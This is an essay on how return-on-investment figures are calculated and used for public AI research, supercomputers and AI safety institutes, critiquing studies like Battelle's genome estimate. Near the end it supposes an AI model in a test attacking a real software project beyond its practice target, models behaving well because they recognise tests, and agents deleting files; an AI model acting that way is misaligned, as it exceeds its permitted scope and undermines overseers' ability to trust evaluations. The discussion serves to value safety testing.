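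The careers of James and Janet Baker connect most of the entries in the table. They moved to Carnegie Mellon as graduate students because it was a main contractor for the 1971 program. While other groups gave their computers rules of English and facts about the speaker, the Bakers relied purely on statistics, such as the probability that one word follows another. Their system soon did better than its rivals. They worked for IBM and then the Exxon subsidiary before founding Dragon Systems in 1982. The company survived its early years partly on government contracts.

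In July 1997, Dragon released software that could take ordinary continuous dictation, 26 years after DARPA's speech recognition program began. A study that tracked the effects of funding for 15 years, as Fieldhouse and Mertens do, would have stopped in 1986 and found almost no return.

One way to decide how much of today's value to credit to public money is a *reliance rule*, which counts everything that depended on that money at some point. Suppose speech recognition is worth $10 billion this year and its value has grown by 10% a year. Both numbers are invented; the National Research Council gives only a forecast from the late 1990s that sales would reach $4 billion in 2001. Dragon's product descends from the Carnegie Mellon work, and its methods influenced the field, so on a generous reading the rule credits public money with the whole $10 billion.

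A *years-gained rule* credits public money only with making the technology arrive sooner. If speech recognition is worth $10 billion today and its value has grown 10% a year, it was worth $10 billion ÷ 1.1^5, or $6.2 billion, five years ago. If the field would be five years behind without public money, speech recognition would be worth that $6.2 billion now, and public money gets credit for the remaining $3.8 billion.

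| Rule | Credit to public money ($ billion) | Share of today's value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 10.0 | 100% |
| Ten years gained | 6.1 | 61% |
| Five years gained | 3.8 | 38% |
| Two years gained | 1.7 | 17% |
| Others would have caught up by now | 0 | 0% |

The reliance rule can't be a correct way to divide value, because under it IBM and Bell Laboratories could each claim the same $10 billion. It shows only that public money was involved somewhere in the chain.

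The number of years gained is a matter of judgment. IBM kept working on speech when DARPA stopped, and statisticians and engineers outside AI had developed much of the mathematics. IBM released a competing product a month after Dragon's. But IBM had employed the Bakers and taken part in DARPA's programs, so its product doesn't show what it would have achieved alone. The Bakers had left because they thought IBM was too slow to bring products to market. DARPA's evaluations, which tested everyone's systems on the same material, led the competing teams to adopt the best methods quickly.

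Two to five years seems a reasonable guess for the products of 1997. The share of today's value is probably lower than that guess implies, because neural networks trained on huge amounts of recorded speech have largely replaced the methods used then.

Inexpensive research can pay for itself even if it gets credit for only a small share of the gain. Adjusted for inflation and OMB's 7% discount rate, the $15 million that DARPA spent in the 1970s is equivalent to roughly $350 million in 2001. If sales reached the forecast $4 billion a year and the net gain to makers and users was a tenth of sales, that gain would be $400 million a year. The 1970s program would then have paid for itself within a year under the reliance rule, or in six or seven years with credit for 17% of the gain. Including DARPA's spending from 1984 onward would lengthen both periods.

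### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Advocates of public funding often make much bigger claims about generative AI. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's opinion article *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* traces generative AI to NSF-funded university research and cites a projection that the technology could contribute up to $4.4 trillion a year. Dividing that by the $21.5 billion in NSF awards would give an annual return of about 205:1. The article doesn't make this calculation, which would apply the reliance rule to a forecast.

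Many more contributors helped develop neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Decades later, much of the revival of this research took place in Canada, where Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had Canadian public support. In 2012 the group built AlexNet, which greatly improved image recognition. It learned from labeled images that American academics had collected, and it ran on chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. Google bought the group's startup in 2013, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

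American taxpayers benefited from Canadian research, and many of its commercial gains went to American companies. De Souza and colleagues think openly accessible science is one way the gains from research cross borders. An estimate of a country's return on AI research should exclude benefits that came from other countries' spending, which is very hard to do when everyone reads the same papers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, also has mixed origins. The US Air Force and the NSF supported early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton at the University of Massachusetts. In the early 1990s, an IBM researcher used the approach to build a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. Sutton later continued the research in Canada. DeepMind, a private British company that Google bought in 2014, combined reinforcement learning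 with neural networks to master video games and Go. AI companies now use it to train language models to write code, about 40 years after the first grants.

An evaluator who ranked public investments in AI research in the late 1990s would have got the order badly wrong. The National Research Council cites a review that put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year, some 70% of all commercial AI, so neural networks would have looked like a minor investment. The portfolio's cost should still include the money spent on expert systems.

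### What another public dollar would add

Next year's budget depends on the marginal return, which past successes don't establish. DARPA once paid for most American AI research, but private funding is now far larger. *Measuring AI's Economic Impact* (Coyle, 2025) cites an estimate that venture capital investors put about $200 billion into AI in 2025, over 60 times federal spending on AI research in 2022. The comparison is crude because venture money also pays for data centers and sales staff, and the estimate leaves out what large companies spend from their own revenue. But public research is plainly a small part of the total.

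Another public dollar for AI research could be worth less if a company would eventually make the same discovery without it. If the company would make it a year later, the grant buys only a year's head start. CSET's *Spurring Science* found that industry received 23% of the US government's AI research grants between 2017 and May 2023, about four times its share in other fields. Some of those firms may have been doing work that had no commercial buyer, but others might have gone ahead without the grant.

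Academic researchers also have much less computing power with which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

In this model, a researcher with a tenth as much computing power as a colleague in industry makes about 35% as much progress (0.1^0.45), and one with a hundredth as much makes about 13%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the exponents are uncertain and the model describes work at AI companies. Still, they suggest that hiring more academics without giving them more computing power would bring a poor return, and that extra computing power helps most when it goes to researchers who have little.

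Small experiments may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better algorithms have helped builders of large models more than builders of small ones. A university team that can afford only small models might therefore discard an idea that would have worked very well in large ones.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If so, an academic with a good idea has more to contribute than if progress came mainly from spending more on computing. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

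This is good evidence that ideas matter, from someone with access to the company's own data. Outsiders have found the question hard to settle. One estimate is that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Critics argue that this is too high because the largest training runs also tended to use the best algorithms.

Kaplan's account less clearly favors public research. Companies improving their algorithms this quickly will probably find many ideas soon after a university does, if not before. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training a leading model may need less computing than outsiders assumed, but working out how to train it still takes many experiments.

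The argument for a higher marginal return starts from spillovers. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says they lead companies to invest too little in research even when they spend heavily on AI. Each open idea can also improve more spending when the industry is large. An idea that made $200 billion of annual spending 0.1% more productive would be worth $200 million a year, or $100 million in total if companies would otherwise have found it six months later. Either sum would repay a typical research grant many times over, though most grants don't produce such an idea.

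Public money probably adds most to research when companies can't keep the benefits for themselves or would rather not know the results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund tests of advanced AI systems the way they fund measurement standards, and protect the testers from the companies whose systems they evaluate. Open research may be getting scarcer relative to private research. Academics who move to industry publish much less, and work funded by large technology companies has a declining presence at the top AI conferences.

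Both arguments can be right about different projects. Suppose a new training method would return 10:1 if nobody else developed it, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do so just as soon. The expected return on public money is then 1:1. A set of public tests might return only 3:1, but if there is a 10% chance that a company would produce it, the expected return is 2.7:1. On this reasoning, another dollar for general model development probably returns less than public AI research has in the past, while another dollar for neglected open work could return more.

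Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities. Funding agencies could start by taking a sample of the good AI proposals they turned down and checking whether a company or another funder supported the same work within five years.

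## Return claims in budgets for AI research and public computing

Governments have to set budgets for AI research, although nobody has measured the return on an additional dollar of it. People who want larger budgets often cite figures calculated for genetics or supercomputing, but most of those calculations measure something other than a return.

### How the Human Genome Project came to return 141:1

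The most famous borrowed figure concerns the Human Genome Project, the public effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the whole of human DNA. Battelle (2011), an American research organization, put the federal cost at $5.6 billion in 2010 prices and the resulting economic output at $796 billion, a ratio of about 141:1.

Battelle used an input-output model, which is essentially a table of what each industry buys from the others. The model starts with direct spending, then adds suppliers' sales and what everyone involved spends on things like rent and food. The total is the output multiplier effect that HM Treasury and OMB tell analysts not to count as a benefit.

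| Source of the output, 1988–2010 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own spending | 16.8 | 2% |
| Later federal research on genomics | 21.5 | 3% |
| Genomics companies, and drug companies' genomics research | 757.9 | 95% |

The first row is the project's cost multiplied by 2.98, so doubling the cost would have doubled the estimated impact. The model would have produced the same figure if the scientists had failed to read a single gene, because they would still have spent their salaries. The economist Bruce Weinberg told Drake, in *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, that the people who sequenced the genome are a cost of the project and not a benefit.

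The last row credits the project with an entire industry. Battelle counted jobs at specialist genomics firms from 1993, when the government had spent only a fifth of the project's money. Those firms employed about 15,000 people then and 37,000 in 2010, so the finished genome can have had little to do with about 40% of the later jobs. Battelle also counted drug companies' spending on genomics research, which is another cost. Some industry leaders told Battelle that their industry would not exist without the project. They may be right, but crediting the project on that basis applies the reliance rule from the speech recognition example, and the companies' own investors could claim the same billions.

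Output also counts the same goods repeatedly. If a farmer sells wheat for $1, a miller turns it into flour worth $2 and a baker sells the bread for $3, output is $6, although the customer has only $3 worth of bread. Economists avoid this by using value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. Battelle's 2013 update, *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy*, gives both measures, so readers can see how much of the headline output figure is value added.

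| Calculation, 1988–2012 | Benefit ($ billion) | Federal cost ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output, project cost only | 965.6 | 5.4 | 178:1 |
| Add later federal spending on genomics | 965.6 | 14.5 | 67:1 |
| Use value added instead of output | 461.7 | 14.5 | 32:1 |
| Leave out suppliers and household spending | 116.7 | 14.5 | 8:1 |
| Assume the same people and capital would have produced 90% as much elsewhere | 11.7 | 14.5 | 0.8:1 |

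Battelle published the first two ratios (it gives the second as 65:1). The 90% in the last row is invented, but the calculation should include a figure like it because most biologists and engineers would have found other work. None of the rows includes what companies invested.

The 0.8:1 ratio isn't the project's true return either, since it leaves out the people genetic medicine has kept alive or made healthier, which was the point of the project. Weinberg called the project's value unquestionable but said its dollar value was hard to know. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the 2011 report, defended the model as the best way to see the big picture. He also said his team had not considered what else the money could have done, and a return can't be calculated without knowing that.

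Both sponsors stood to benefit from a high estimate. The foundation of Life Technologies, which sold sequencing machines, paid for the first report. United for Medical Research, a coalition that campaigns for larger NIH budgets, paid for the second. President Obama cited the figure of $140 per dollar in 2013 and again in January 2015, when he launched a program on personalized medicine. Levitan (2015) pointed out in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* that Battelle had by then published the much lower ratio that includes later spending.

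### Surveys of supercomputer users

Even larger numbers circulate in supercomputing. Hyperion Research, a market research firm formerly part of IDC, asks project leaders what they spent on supercomputing and what their projects earned. *Creating Economic Models Showing the Relationship Between Investments in HPC* (Joseph, Conway and Dekate, 2013) reported the pilot survey's results, based on 67 projects: average revenue of $357 and average profit or savings of $39 for each dollar spent on high-performance computing (HPC). *To Create Full-Scale Predictive Economic Models on ROI and Innovation* (Joseph, 2017) raised these figures to $551 and $52. *Hyperion Study Tracks Rise and Impact of Linux Supercomputers* (2022) gives $509 and $47, from 175 projects.

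The return on computing is the profit it adds to a project. Revenue overstates this because a company has to pay its staff and suppliers out of it. Total profit is closer, but it includes what the project would have earned without the computing. Suppose a carmaker spends $1 million on simulated crash tests for a model that earns a profit of $47 million. If it would have earned $45 million by crashing real prototypes instead, the computing added $2 million, a return of 2:1.

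Joseph understood this problem and had planned to separate the effect of computing from everything else that makes a project succeed. But the team discarded more than half of the examples it had collected because it could not trust them, and it never did the analysis of causes. Discarding them was the right decision, but the published averages are still correlations. They also come from people who had completed a project and were willing to discuss it. The pilot survey produced a list of "success stories" as well as the ratios, which suggests that projects may have come to the researchers' attention because they had succeeded.

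The US Energy Department paid for the first two surveys, including a $410,000 grant for the pilot. It is also the world's largest buyer of supercomputers, according to Joseph. Ball's *New Report Quantifies Value and Impact of Research at NERSC* describes a later Hyperion study, which one of the department's own computing centers commissioned for its 50th anniversary and which drew on 42 interviews with some of the center's top users. HPE, which sells supercomputers, uses the $47 figure in its marketing and attributes it to 763 organizations.

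Hyperion has since studied returns on AI projects. insideHPC's *Hyperion Research Releases AI in HPC ROI Study* (2025) gives as its first highlight that 75.8% of sites felt their AI projects had met or exceeded expectations. This figure measures satisfaction, and a project could meet a site's low expectations while losing money.

These surveys are decent evidence that some companies earn a great deal from projects that use supercomputers. But a government can't use them to estimate the return on a public AI cluster, because most of the cluster's users don't sell anything.

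### Replacement cost: the XSEDE studies

A more careful method is to estimate what the same services would have cost on the open market. Researchers applied it to XSEDE, a network that the NSF funded from 2011 to 2022 to help scientists use supercomputers at universities across the country. XSEDE handled applications for computing time, trained users, and lent out experts who made software run faster. Separate grants funded the computers.

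Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, multiplied the quantity of each service by a market price. Their cautious estimate valued supercomputer training at the price of a Microsoft Excel course, and their preferred estimate valued it at the price of a course in running Linux systems. For services without a market price, they asked recipients how much staff time the work would have taken them. The ratio of market value to cost was 1.87 on the cautious estimate and 3.24 on the preferred one.

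A good part of the lower figure comes from one case. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, had expected to need $75 million of extra hardware, until its staff and XSEDE's made the software more efficient. Stewart and colleagues credited XSEDE with half of that saving, or $37.5 million. Without it, the cautious ratio for the whole period falls to about 1.6, and the ratio for that year falls from 2.4 to 1.0. The saving looks real, because the NSF had refused to buy the hardware and LIGO finished its analysis without it. But if the NSF would never have paid, the alternative to better software was less science, and the value of the lost science may not equal the price of the hardware.

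Replacement cost can overstate what a service is worth to its users. A student who takes a free course might not have paid $1,000 for it, in which case the course is worth less than $1,000 to that student. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider what would have happened without XSEDE. They also count as an advantage the staff time that universities supplied without NSF funding, including that of more than 700 "campus champions". This staff time improves the government's return, but the universities still paid for it, so the return to society is lower.

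The method does suit the narrower question of whether a government that has already decided to provide a service should run it or buy it. Several of the study's authors worked for XSEDE, including its head, John Towns, but they published their data, and the prices they used are mostly modest. XSEDE was probably a good deal compared with buying the same help commercially.

A second study, *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure* (Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues, 2024), tried to value the research itself. It compared a cost of $308 million from 2016 to 2022, this time including the computers, with results valued at $4.7 billion to more than $22.7 billion.

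| Result | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Research grants that users won | about 2,600 |
| Lives saved (1,000 at $1 million each) | 1,000 |
| Protection of the environment | 1,000 |
| Students trained | 56 |
| Papers, patents, software, know-how and a Nobel Prize | 35 |
| Software for allocating computers to Covid-19 research | 0.7 |

Grants make up more than half of the total. A grant pays for research, so it is a cost, and much of the money would have gone to other scientists if XSEDE's users had not won it. Battelle made the same mistake with salaries. The next two rows are round numbers. For example, average tornado deaths in the United States fell from 84 a year to 45, and the study infers that forecasting research on XSEDE contributed to saving those 39 lives a year. Better warnings, better buildings and luck may also have helped.

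The remaining rows total $92 million, or 30 cents per dollar spent. That is surely too low, because the study values a scientific paper at $1,475, which is roughly what a journal charges to publish one and too little to justify funding the research.

Snapp-Childs and colleagues make better use of their numbers when they calculate how much of the credit XSEDE would need for the spending to break even. It would need about 7% at the $4.7 billion valuation, or about 15% if the grants are excluded. A reader can then judge whether 15% is plausible for a network that supplied the computing but not the scientists or the ideas. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025), which cites the XSEDE work, argues that "reasonable but imperfect" valuations are far better than none. That is true when readers can see the imperfections, but doubtful when a budget meeting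 is given only the ratio.

### British studies of national supercomputers

In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh announced that ARCHER2, the national supercomputer it hosts, had returned £8.30 for every £1 of public money. The announcement, *UK's supercomputer delivers £8 to economy for every £1 spent* (2026), reports benefits of more than £4.2 billion over five years, against costs of £100 million for the machine and £400 million for the research done on it.

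The analysts were right to include the £400 million. Dividing the benefits by the price of the machine alone would have given 42:1, much as Battelle did when it left out later research. But according to Futurescot, £3.7 billion of the benefits came from academic research and only £517 million from new companies, products and skills. The £517 million roughly covers the costs, so any return above 1:1 depends on how the consultants valued academic research.

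The consultancy, London Economics, had earlier studied ten years of British investment in supercomputing. Its report, *EPSRC's investments in High Performance Computing Infrastructure* (2022), has an annex on papers about research spillovers. The consultants probably took a return on research from such papers and applied it to the grants, and they may well have done the same for ARCHER2. If so, the £8.30 mostly reflects what economists already believed about research in general. It is very close to the average in *The value of public R&D* (2025), in which DSIT, the British science department, estimates that £1 of civil public research brings £8 in net benefits over the long term.

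Without ARCHER2, the £400 million would probably have paid for other research. If the £4.2 billion does not already account for this, the return on the machine itself could be quite different.

| If other research returned | It would have produced | ARCHER2 added | Return on the £100 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 per £1 | £2.4 billion | £1.8 billion | 18:1 |
| £8 per £1 | £3.2 billion | £1.0 billion | 10:1 |
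| £10 per £1 | £4.0 billion | £0.2 billion | 2:1 |

All three assumptions are within the range of credible estimates. UKRI's *ARCHER2 High Performance Computer Evaluation, Nov 2025* notes that London Economics compared ARCHER2 with two alternative scenarios, which is more than most such studies do. A press release that gives a single ratio doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of scenario. UKRI's *Impact of EPSRC's investments in HPC infrastructure* gives a range of 6.5:1 to 19.5:1 for the earlier ten-year study.

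The research council EPSRC, one of ARCHER2's two funders, also commissioned its evaluation. The contract notice, Stotles' *UKRI-3988*, describes a £135,279 study to "demonstrate the impact and success" of the machine. London Economics' *ARCHER2 Survey* tells users that their answers would "help make future funding cases". Users who want a new supercomputer therefore have a strong reason to answer generously, though none of this proves that the calculation is biased.

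Another British center got a much lower result by counting mainly its business clients' gains. The Hartree Centre (2022), which helps companies use supercomputing, estimated a net benefit of up to £27.5 million to those clients and £7.1 million from its own operating expenditure, against an initial capital investment of £37.5 million. That is about 0.9:1, or 0.7:1 without the operating expenditure benefit. The ratio should rise, because the study began only four years after the center opened. But the gap between 0.9 and 8.3 is probably due more to differences in how the returns were calculated than to differences in the computers.

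ARCHER2 is also a poor model for an AI cluster. It runs on conventional processors, and scientists use it for work such as climate and materials simulations. An AI cluster costs more per chip, serves different users, and competes with a huge private industry.

### What governments claim for AI research and computing

Most of the large public plans for AI don't cite a return ratio. They promise other kinds of benefits or use the word "return" without giving a number.

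| Plan | Benefit claimed | Basis for the claim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (US, 2021) | "significant returns on investment" from using AI in other sciences | No figure accompanies the claim | Asked for $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Wider access to computing, more innovation, more trustworthy AI | Researchers' unmet need for computing and data | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years in January 2023 |
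| Genesis Mission (US) | To "multiply the return on taxpayer investment into research and development" | No calculation in the presidential order | The Energy Department announced over $320 million in December 2025 |
| UK computing plan | Up to £47 billion a year from AI across the economy | An IMF estimate of AI's effect on productivity | Up to £2 billion by 2030, as of July 2025 |
| EU AI factories and gigafactories | A "CERN for AI", open to smaller companies as well as large ones | Comparison with the physics laboratory; investors' pledges | €20 billion fund for gigafactories, announced in February 2025 |

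Congress created the National Security Commission on AI to advise it on competition in the technology. In *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its final report, the commission asked Congress to double civilian AI research funding every year, from $1 billion in 2020 to a target of $32 billion. That target is more than a third of what the government spent on all civilian research in 2024, and Congress provided far less. Even if past research returned 5:1, that ratio would be a bad guide to the returns on a program that grew so quickly, because much of the money would probably have gone into higher pay.

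The National AI Research Resource is a plan to give American academics shared computing, data and software. The NSF started a pilot in January 2024, with computing from other agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By the end of 2025 Congress had not funded the full version. The task force that planned it justified it on grounds of access and fairness and gave no return ratio, which makes its case harder to check numerically but arguably more honest.

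President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up research by connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers and data with AI systems. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. If civilian research costs about $90 billion a year and returns $5 for every dollar spent, doubling its productivity would be worth an extra $450 billion a year, over a thousand times the $320 million. That ratio shows only that the goal is ambitious. AI has greatly sped up parts of science in 2026, but most of the famous results came from company models, so the department would have to show what its own program added.

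The British figure of £47 billion is an estimate of what might happen if the whole economy fully adopted AI. A hospital or law firm can adopt AI by using commercial systems, whatever the government spends on computers for researchers. Dividing £47 billion by the computing budget would therefore credit that budget with all the gains from AI, including those that don't depend on it.

The European Commission said its InvestAI initiative would mobilize €200 billion, including €150 billion pledged by private companies. Comparing the public money with the private money invested alongside it gives a leverage ratio, another number that readers can mistake for a return. Both sums are costs, and the ratio doesn't show whether the companies would have invested anyway. By October 2025 the EU had chosen sites for 19 AI factories, which are public supercomputing centers that also support companies. The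 planned gigafactories are much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

### Whether the figures changed any decision

The best evidence that a return figure affected a budget comes from XSEDE. Stewart and colleagues recall that the NSF was seriously considering breaking up the network and returning to separate supercomputer centers. An early version of their study showed in 2015 that this would cost more, and they say that this version "and other factors" ended the discussion. The NSF extended the project in 2016. Snapp-Childs and colleagues know of three facilities that shrank or closed partly because their managers had no clear answer about financial value. One, a supercomputing center in Alaska, closed in 2015 after the Defense Department's funding ended and the university had to pay for it.

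These are the recollections of people who ran XSEDE and wrote the studies, and they acknowledge that the NSF's discussions were never published. But the story is believable, partly because the claim is modest. The NSF had two ways of providing the same service, and the study compared their costs. A ratio is much more likely to determine a choice like that than whether a country should have an AI program.

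In Britain, by contrast, a high published return did not protect a planned supercomputer when money was short. The study with returns of 6.5:1 to 19.5:1 had been public for two years when a new government shelved the £800 million machine in Edinburgh in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing, because its predecessor had not set the money aside. EPSRC commissioned the ARCHER2 evaluation that October, but the government revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, with up to £750 million, nine months before the £8.30 figure came out. Officials may have seen early results, and the older study may have helped supporters keep the project alive.

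Similarly, the science department published the £8 average for British research in October 2025, four months after the Treasury had set the total research budget. The figure could have influenced how the department shared out the money, or the department could have used it to present a decision already made.

The Scientist's *The Payoff of Big Science* recounts that Obama used the return figure for the American genome project and also proposed $100 million for brain research, with the promise of similar returns. No evidence has turned up that he would have proposed a different sum without the figure. The science policy analyst Barry Bozeman predicted in 2011 that people who already wanted such programs to grow would find Battelle's report useful. That seems about right for most of these figures, which help supporters argue their case but rarely create new supporters.

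Other motives are much more prominent in the documents. The National Security Commission on AI opened its argument with Sputnik and wrote of "heightened geopolitical technology competition". It also worried that companies were hiring away professors and graduate students. In his order, Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. European leaders talk about depending less on American technology.

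Regional interests are harder to document because officials seldom give them as the main reason. XSEDE's partners and subcontractors were spread over 33 states, which may have helped its standing in Congress, and the Edinburgh machine brings money and skilled jobs to Scotland. Stated motives are weak evidence too, since a politician may mention China to win support, just as another mentions 141:1. But a government building computers for security or independence would probably build them at a return of 2:1 as readily as at 8:1. If those are the real reasons, the debate should be about whether public computing delivers security or independence, which none of the return studies measures.

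### The case against public AI computing, and the case for it

Critics see public AI clusters as a subsidy to chip makers. Much of the price of a cluster goes to Nvidia or one of its few competitors, which earn high profit margins. When Britain or the EU buys a cluster, most of that profit goes abroad. An output multiplier can make the purchase look like a benefit even though it is the largest single cost.

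This criticism is strong when the aim is to support a national industry, but weaker when researchers need the computing anyway, because they would otherwise rent similar chips from a cloud company that also bought them from Nvidia. Snapp-Childs and colleagues cite several comparisons in which public facilities cost much less than commercial services. Those comparisons come largely from people who run public facilities. They also assume the machines are busy, and a half-used cluster costs twice as much per hour of use as a fully used one.

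Obsolescence is a more serious worry. ARCHER2 was intended to last five years, and Snapp-Childs and colleagues assume the same for American machines. At £750 million, the new Edinburgh machine would cost £150 million a year over five years, before electricity and staff. If researchers stop wanting its chips after three years, the cost rises to £250 million a year. Planning and construction can also take years, during which the best available chips improve. Governments can reduce the risk by buying in stages or renting part of the capacity, although renting is expensive when demand is steady.

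Supporters reply that universities can't do some kinds of AI research without public computing. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) made this case for American academics before the recent boom. It argued that industry concentrates on near-term solutions while universities ask many of the fundamental long-term questions, and it called for a national AI infrastructure with sustained federal funding. The roadmap was an NSF-funded appeal by the people who would receive the money. The gap in computing power that it described has since grown far wider.

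The amount of public computing needed to close the gap depends on what researchers want to do. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training suggests that 10^26 operations is now enough for a leading model. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half to do that many, even with no other users. A European gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips would need about a month. So a national machine of the present size can't reasonably build frontier models, but a gigafactory could, at least if its researchers already knew how. Learning how takes many more experiments, and companies don't publish most of theirs.

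Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Suppose a university team wants a million test answers, each about 1,500 words long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word or word fragment it produces. That requires around 4 × 10^20 operations, which Isambard-AI could do in under a quarter of an hour, even at a tenth of its peak speed. Public computing is therefore much easier to justify for testing AI systems than for competing with the companies that build them. Access is the harder problem for testers, because the companies with the strongest models don't let outsiders download them.

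## Return claims and the funding of AI safety work

The value of testing an AI system is hard to estimate, even though the test may take little computing. AI safety work includes testing advanced systems for dangerous behavior, finding ways to prevent it, and writing standards for developers. When this work succeeds, it prevents an accident or attack, so there is no recovered payment or shorter queue to count. An agency can estimate what fraud detection adds by holding back some of the leads, but it cannot compare the world with a safety institute to the same world without one.

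The benefit of AI safety work goes to everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing, and much of it may come from preventing rare but very large losses. If a program has a 1% chance of preventing a $50 billion disaster, its expected benefit is $500 million, but there is a 99% chance that it won't prevent one. An official who judges the program by its results after five years will almost always conclude that it wasted the money.

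ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. Cars crash so often that researchers can check whether safer designs save lives. Researchers should be able to do the same for common AI failures, such as agents deleting files they should have left alone, but it is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened.

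### What governments spend and what they expect from it

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models for the British government. The science department planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025–26 budget. The plan repeats the department's £8 average return for public research but doesn't estimate the institute's own return. When the institute launched a £5 million fund for security research in March 2025, the UK government promised greater public confidence, more use of AI and faster growth, as well as stronger defenses.

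The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, and began as the AI Safety Institute. An announcement listed on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page described its replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The center has since changed its name again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News.

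*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the administration's request to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million. It first gives faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" as reasons for the increase, followed by testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The House Science Committee has also advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

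The EU AI Office is harder to compare with the other two. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models, so its total cost would cover more than safety testing. The act's stated purpose is both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Whether the lack of a return figure costs safety work money

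In principle, payback accounting could put safety work at a disadvantage. A finance ministry with $10 million left to spend might choose a fraud system projected to return $30 million over a testing program whose return it can't quantify. However, no budget paper or hearing has turned up in which officials refused money for AI safety for lack of a demonstrated saving.

The American request for 2027 suggests that other things matter more to funding than return estimates. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, AI is the only program with an increase, of $16.1 million and 34 positions, even though the center has no return ratio. Most of the agency's other research would shrink. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million, although NIST credits one of its encryption standards with a return of up to 1,976:1.

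The British figures are mixed evidence for the theory that safety work is at a disadvantage. DSIT is cutting the institute's budget while increasing its total research spending in real terms, which fits the theory. But DSIT also plans to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk projects and can't promise quick returns either.

The documents do show officials defending safety work by citing its other benefits. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations to maintain America's "competitive edge" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Supporters may talk about competition because they can't put a value on avoided harm, or simply because they care about competition. Either way, the justification could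 affect the work, since a center with a mission to promote American AI has a reason to evaluate American products leniently.

### Putting a value on a test result

Most of what a safety institute produces is information. Suppose an institute gives an AI model a hacking exercise with internet access and its safeguards turned off, and the model attacks a real software project instead of the practice target. The attack does no harm, and the only benefit of the test is the report the institute publishes on it.

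Suppose the institute then repeats the exercise with newer models, which attack less often, but their outputs more often mention being tested. Readers of the report couldn't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at detecting tests.

Economists value information by how much it improves decisions. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A flawed agent would do $500 million of harm, and safeguards that prevent all of it cost $20 million. Without a test, the company would add the safeguards, because they cost less than the expected harm of $50 million. With a perfect test, it would add them only if the agent were flawed, which lowers their expected cost to $2 million. The test is therefore worth $18 million.

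| Share of flawed agents the test catches | Expected cost of safeguards and harm ($ million) | Value of the test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20.0 | |
| 100% | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 80% | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 0 |

The test that catches half of the flawed agents has no value here, because an agent that passes it still has an expected harm of about $26 million, so the company should add the safeguards whatever the result. The test has value only if it catches more than about 63% of flawed agents. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the test will catch fewer flaws, and it could lose all its value while still catching many of them.

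The value of a test also depends on how many people can use the result. Every company considering buying the model can use a published test, at almost no extra cost. ABC News reports that the American center has stopped publishing its research, so each test now informs fewer decisions. To value the report on the hacking exercise, an analyst would have to find out which decisions it changed, at the model's developer and elsewhere, estimate what those changes were worth, and subtract the cost of the test, including any time the software project's staff lost.

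### Break-even analysis

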